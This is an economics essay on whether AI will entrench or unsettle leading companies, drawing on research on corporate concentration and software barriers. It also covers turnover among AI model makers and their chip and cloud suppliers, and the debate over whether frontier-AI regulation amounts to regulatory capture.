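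In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics to show that the top 1% of American corporations increased their share of corporate assets from 70% in the early 1930s to 97% by 2018. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. In an earlier draft (2021), they found that the timing and size of the rise in each industry closely matched that industry's investment in research and information technology. If AI works like earlier information technology, it might push concentration higher.

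The tax tables group companies by size without naming them, so they cannot show whether the same companies stayed on top. Concentration and displacement both rose between 1970 and 2000, so large companies can take over more of the economy while still replacing each other. A larger share of the economy also doesn't necessarily give companies more power over customers. A supermarket chain that opens in a new town adds to national concentration but gives the town's shoppers another choice. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profitability.

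### Why leaders fell, and why they now fall less often

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the management scholar Clayton Christensen argued that well-run companies lose their markets by listening to their best customers. American mini-mills, which melted scrap in electric furnaces, could at first make only cheap reinforcing bars. Managers at the big steelmakers behaved sensibly at each step and were glad to give up that low-profit business, but the mini-mills improved until they could make better steel too.

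Leading companies have also lost their secrets when employees left. In 1957 eight employees left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and in 1968 two of them left Fairchild to found Intel. Governments sometimes forced leading companies to share what they knew. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents for free, and another settlement broke up the company in 1984.

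Displacement of leading companies began to fall shortly after Christensen's book appeared. In *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000*, Bessen (2022) attributes the change to software that large companies build for their own use, on which they spend about $240 billion a year. Walmart's systems track more than 100,000 products per store, and big banks use customers' spending records to tailor credit card offers. A startup may have a better idea but lack the system needed to sell it alongside thousands of other products. Rivals find these systems hard to copy, and Bessen argues that departing staff now spread the knowledge behind them more slowly, partly because more contracts forbid people to join competitors.

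Bessen and colleagues also tested other explanations. When displacement fell, the gap between top firms and their nearest rivals grew sharply in software investment but did not change in mergers, research spending or lobbying. Industries with higher markups had more displacement, so high prices did not protect leaders. The researchers conclude that software accounts for most of the decline in displacement and that the link appears to be causal.

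Acquisitions may matter more than their number suggests. Bessen points out that dominant firms have bought other companies less often since the late 1990s, but a few purchases can be decisive. Facebook paid $1 billion in 2012 for Instagram, which had 13 employees, and a count of mergers treats that deal the same as any other.

The challengers may also have become weaker. *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2021) uses patents to show that small firms' inventions were more incremental in the 2000s than in the 1990s. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the largest firms' share of patents combining technologies in new ways fell until about 2000 and then rebounded sharply. The software barrier could have caused both changes, because a startup that expects to be shut out has less reason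 to attempt anything ambitious. They could equally be separate causes of lower turnover, in which case cheaper software alone would not restore the turnover of the 1990s.

Rivals' inventions still hurt established companies. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, estimated how exposed each listed American company was to other companies' patents from 1997 to 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with profit growth about 11% lower after one year and 29% lower after five. The more exposed companies also lost market share, though a leading company can lose considerable share and still be in the top four.

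### Whether AI helps leaders or challengers

Leading companies might lose their markets, as Christensen described, if they were slow to adopt AI. So far, large companies have adopted it faster than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in spring 2026, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, use grew only among firms with at least 20 employees. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026) shows that the gap persisted through August in the same survey.

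Part of this gap may exist only because larger firms have more workers. If each worker had an independent 1% chance of using AI, at least one would use it in 92% of firms with 250 workers but in only 4% of firms with four. The number of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

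*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from OpenAI's ChatGPT service for large organisations. The public companies that bought the service were larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than those that did not, but among the buyers, larger companies used it less per employee. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff. Buying AI early therefore does not show that a big company has overcome its inertia, since the people who could reorganise it may be the ones using AI least. The data cover only one product, and most of the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

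Before chatbots, AI helped large companies most. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured companies' AI investment between 2010 and 2018 by counting employees with AI skills. Companies that invested one standard deviation more had about 19.5% more sales growth over the eight years. The benefit was much stronger for companies that were already large, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. Those companies had to hire scarce specialists and supply their own data, but a small business can now rent a capable model for a few dollars a month.

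AI's effect on market power may depend on whether companies develop it or only use it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises an OECD study that found no association between using older, non-generative AI and rising market power. But where a few companies held most of the AI patents, sales were more concentrated and markups grew faster.

Generative AI has so far encouraged new businesses. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that American industries whose tasks suited generative AI had 20% more startup formation after ChatGPT's release than other industries. The new firms were smaller, and more of them appeared in places with little venture capital. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that in Chinese areas with AI expertise, more small firms entered while fewer large ones did. Owners describe a more modest effect. In a survey by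 the payroll company Gusto, *2026 New Business Formation* (2026), only 3% of new owners said they probably would not have started without AI, though half said it made starting much faster or cheaper.

New companies do not necessarily threaten old ones. People were still founding technology startups at a healthy rate while displacement was falling, but the startups had trouble growing. After 2000, firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. If each startup has the same small chance of pushing a bank out of the top four, 20% more startups would shorten the half-life of a top-four place only from 26 years to about 22. Returning to the displacement rate of 2000 would take twice as many startups, or startups twice as likely to succeed.

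There is some evidence that startups are growing faster. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that American startups well placed to use generative AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, then became more productive and moved through funding rounds more quickly. The study covers nearly 95,000 startups, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*. Raising funding faster is still a long way from overtaking a company like Walmart.

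AI's largest effect might be to lower the software barrier. If AI agents could write a system like Walmart's for a hundredth of the cost, the cost of programmers would no longer keep challengers out. But challengers would still lack Walmart's warehouses, its suppliers' trust and its decades of sales records, and Walmart could use the same agents to improve its own system. Cheap software would therefore help challengers most where software is nearly all they lack, as in accounting or design tools, and least where the leader's advantage lies in data or physical assets.

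Customers' habits also protect leading companies, and AI could weaken those habits. Banks keep many customers because moving an account is tedious, but an AI agent could compare every bank's rates each month and do the paperwork for switching. Leading companies may try to block such agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for Perplexity's users.

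AGI would remove one of the ways leading companies have lost their markets. A company whose researchers were all AI systems would have no employees who could leave to found the next Intel. Its managers could also run a larger business before it became too complex, for the reasons Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give about central control. But if other companies could buy the same AGI, they would get the same benefits. Skilled staff would then no longer set an old company apart, and the advantage would go to whoever had the most computing power, customers or land.

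### Turnover among AI companies

The lead in the AI industry has changed often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from May 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place that August. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, announced another change in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Yet the same three companies still made the strongest public models in December 2026, so none of them had lost its place by the top-four measure that Bessen and colleagues use.

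Anthropic also shows that departing staff can still create a serious rival, since a group of former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021.

Users have moved between companies much less than the technical lead has. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) gives earlier figures of 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) puts Gemini at over 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable, but OpenAI was still ahead because everyone who uses a service weekly also counts as a monthly user. Both services grew by roughly half in a year. OpenAI kept its lead in users through several periods when a rival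 had the better model, which suggests that habit and a familiar name already protect it.

Google's growth shows that a new technology does not necessarily ruin the leading companies. When ChatGPT appeared to threaten its search business, Google already had its own AI researchers, chips and data centres, and could put Gemini in front of the billions of people who used its phones and search engine. It also spent heavily to catch up, unlike the steelmakers in Christensen's account, who ignored the mini-mills.

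Businesses appear more willing to switch than individuals. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The Republicans who wrote the report also warned that removing the models later would take years. If so, a model's maker can quickly lose business customers to a cheaper rival, but that rival may then be hard to replace.

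Smaller AI companies can fall fast. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented companions, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid for its platform as just over $32 million, about 3% of that earlier value. The sale still needed court approval, and the service was to keep running under its new owner. Google, one of the largest AI companies, had hired Character.AI's founders and paid to license its technology two years earlier, so it gained from the startup well before the bankruptcy.

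### Stability among their suppliers

The leading sellers of chips and computing power to AI developers have changed much less. Nvidia has sold most of the world's AI chips since before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the world market for cloud computing in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon more or less created that market in 2006, when it began renting out computing systems like those it had built for itself, and has led it since.

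Nvidia and the three big cloud suppliers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, earn money whichever AI model is ahead. A developer that overtakes OpenAI probably trains its model on Nvidia's chips or in one of the three cloud companies' data centres. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Even a boom in small AI startups would add to the suppliers' sales. Bessen welcomes cloud computing because it lets startups rent what only large firms could once afford, but he notes that small firms may become locked in to one provider.

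A supplier's position is harder to copy than a model. A rival can learn from a model's answers or hire its designers, while a new chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. The most serious challenges to Nvidia in America have come from chips designed by Google and Amazon, which already dominate other markets. If these chips succeed, Nvidia will lose its position to other large companies rather than to small ones.

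Dominant market positions can still decay. Intel dominated processors for personal computers and servers for decades, but fell behind in manufacturing and missed the market for AI chips. In November 2024 Nvidia replaced Intel in the Dow Jones index of leading American companies. Chinese chipmakers could displace Nvidia in turn, especially since American export controls have given Chinese customers a reason to buy domestic chips.

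The record is also too short to prove much. Amazon has led cloud computing for twenty years, but by the rule of three, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its hazard of losing that lead is below about 0.15 a year. That would allow a half-life of less than five years. Nvidia has led the AI boom for only a few years, so its record is even weaker evidence.

Turnover among model makers might end if one of them built AGI and stopped selling it. Today a developer earns money by letting other companies use its models, which also lets them compete. A developer whose AI could do any job might earn more by entering its customers' markets. It would still need chips, electricity and government permission, and its suppliers could demand a large share of the profits or enter the developer's markets themselves.

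### Regulation as a brake and as a barrier

Governments can break up a dominant company or make it share what protects it. Bessen recommends that courts make leading companies license their software, open their systems to outsiders and release important data, much as AT&T had to license its patents. In September 2025, a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The government had filed the case in October 2020, almost five years earlier. A remedy that slow can weaken a durable monopoly, but the leading AI model may change several times before a court rules.

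Rules can also protect leaders, because much of the cost of following them is the same for companies of any size. A law that costs each company $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 10% from one that earns $100 million. The European Union's data protection law had this kind of effect when enforcement began in 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that, a week later, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

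Leading companies may therefore support regulation out of self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced AI developers. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

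Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a new California safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies earning less than $500 million a year. That is a good answer for ordinary startups, since few of them will ever train a frontier model. It is weaker for the handful of companies that might overtake Anthropic, because a growing rival would pass the threshold just as it became a threat. A rule can make AI safer and also help the company that proposed it, and neither argument settles whether these rules would do so.

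The compulsory wait could speed up turnover among leading companies. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If each wait delayed a leader's next model by 60 to 90 days but did not delay its followers, they could close half to three quarters of that gap. Turnover would then depend largely on whether the followers could sell to the leader's customers. The congressional report on Chinese models recommends banning them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Whatever its merits for security, a ban would protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors and from the companies best placed to catch up during a wait.
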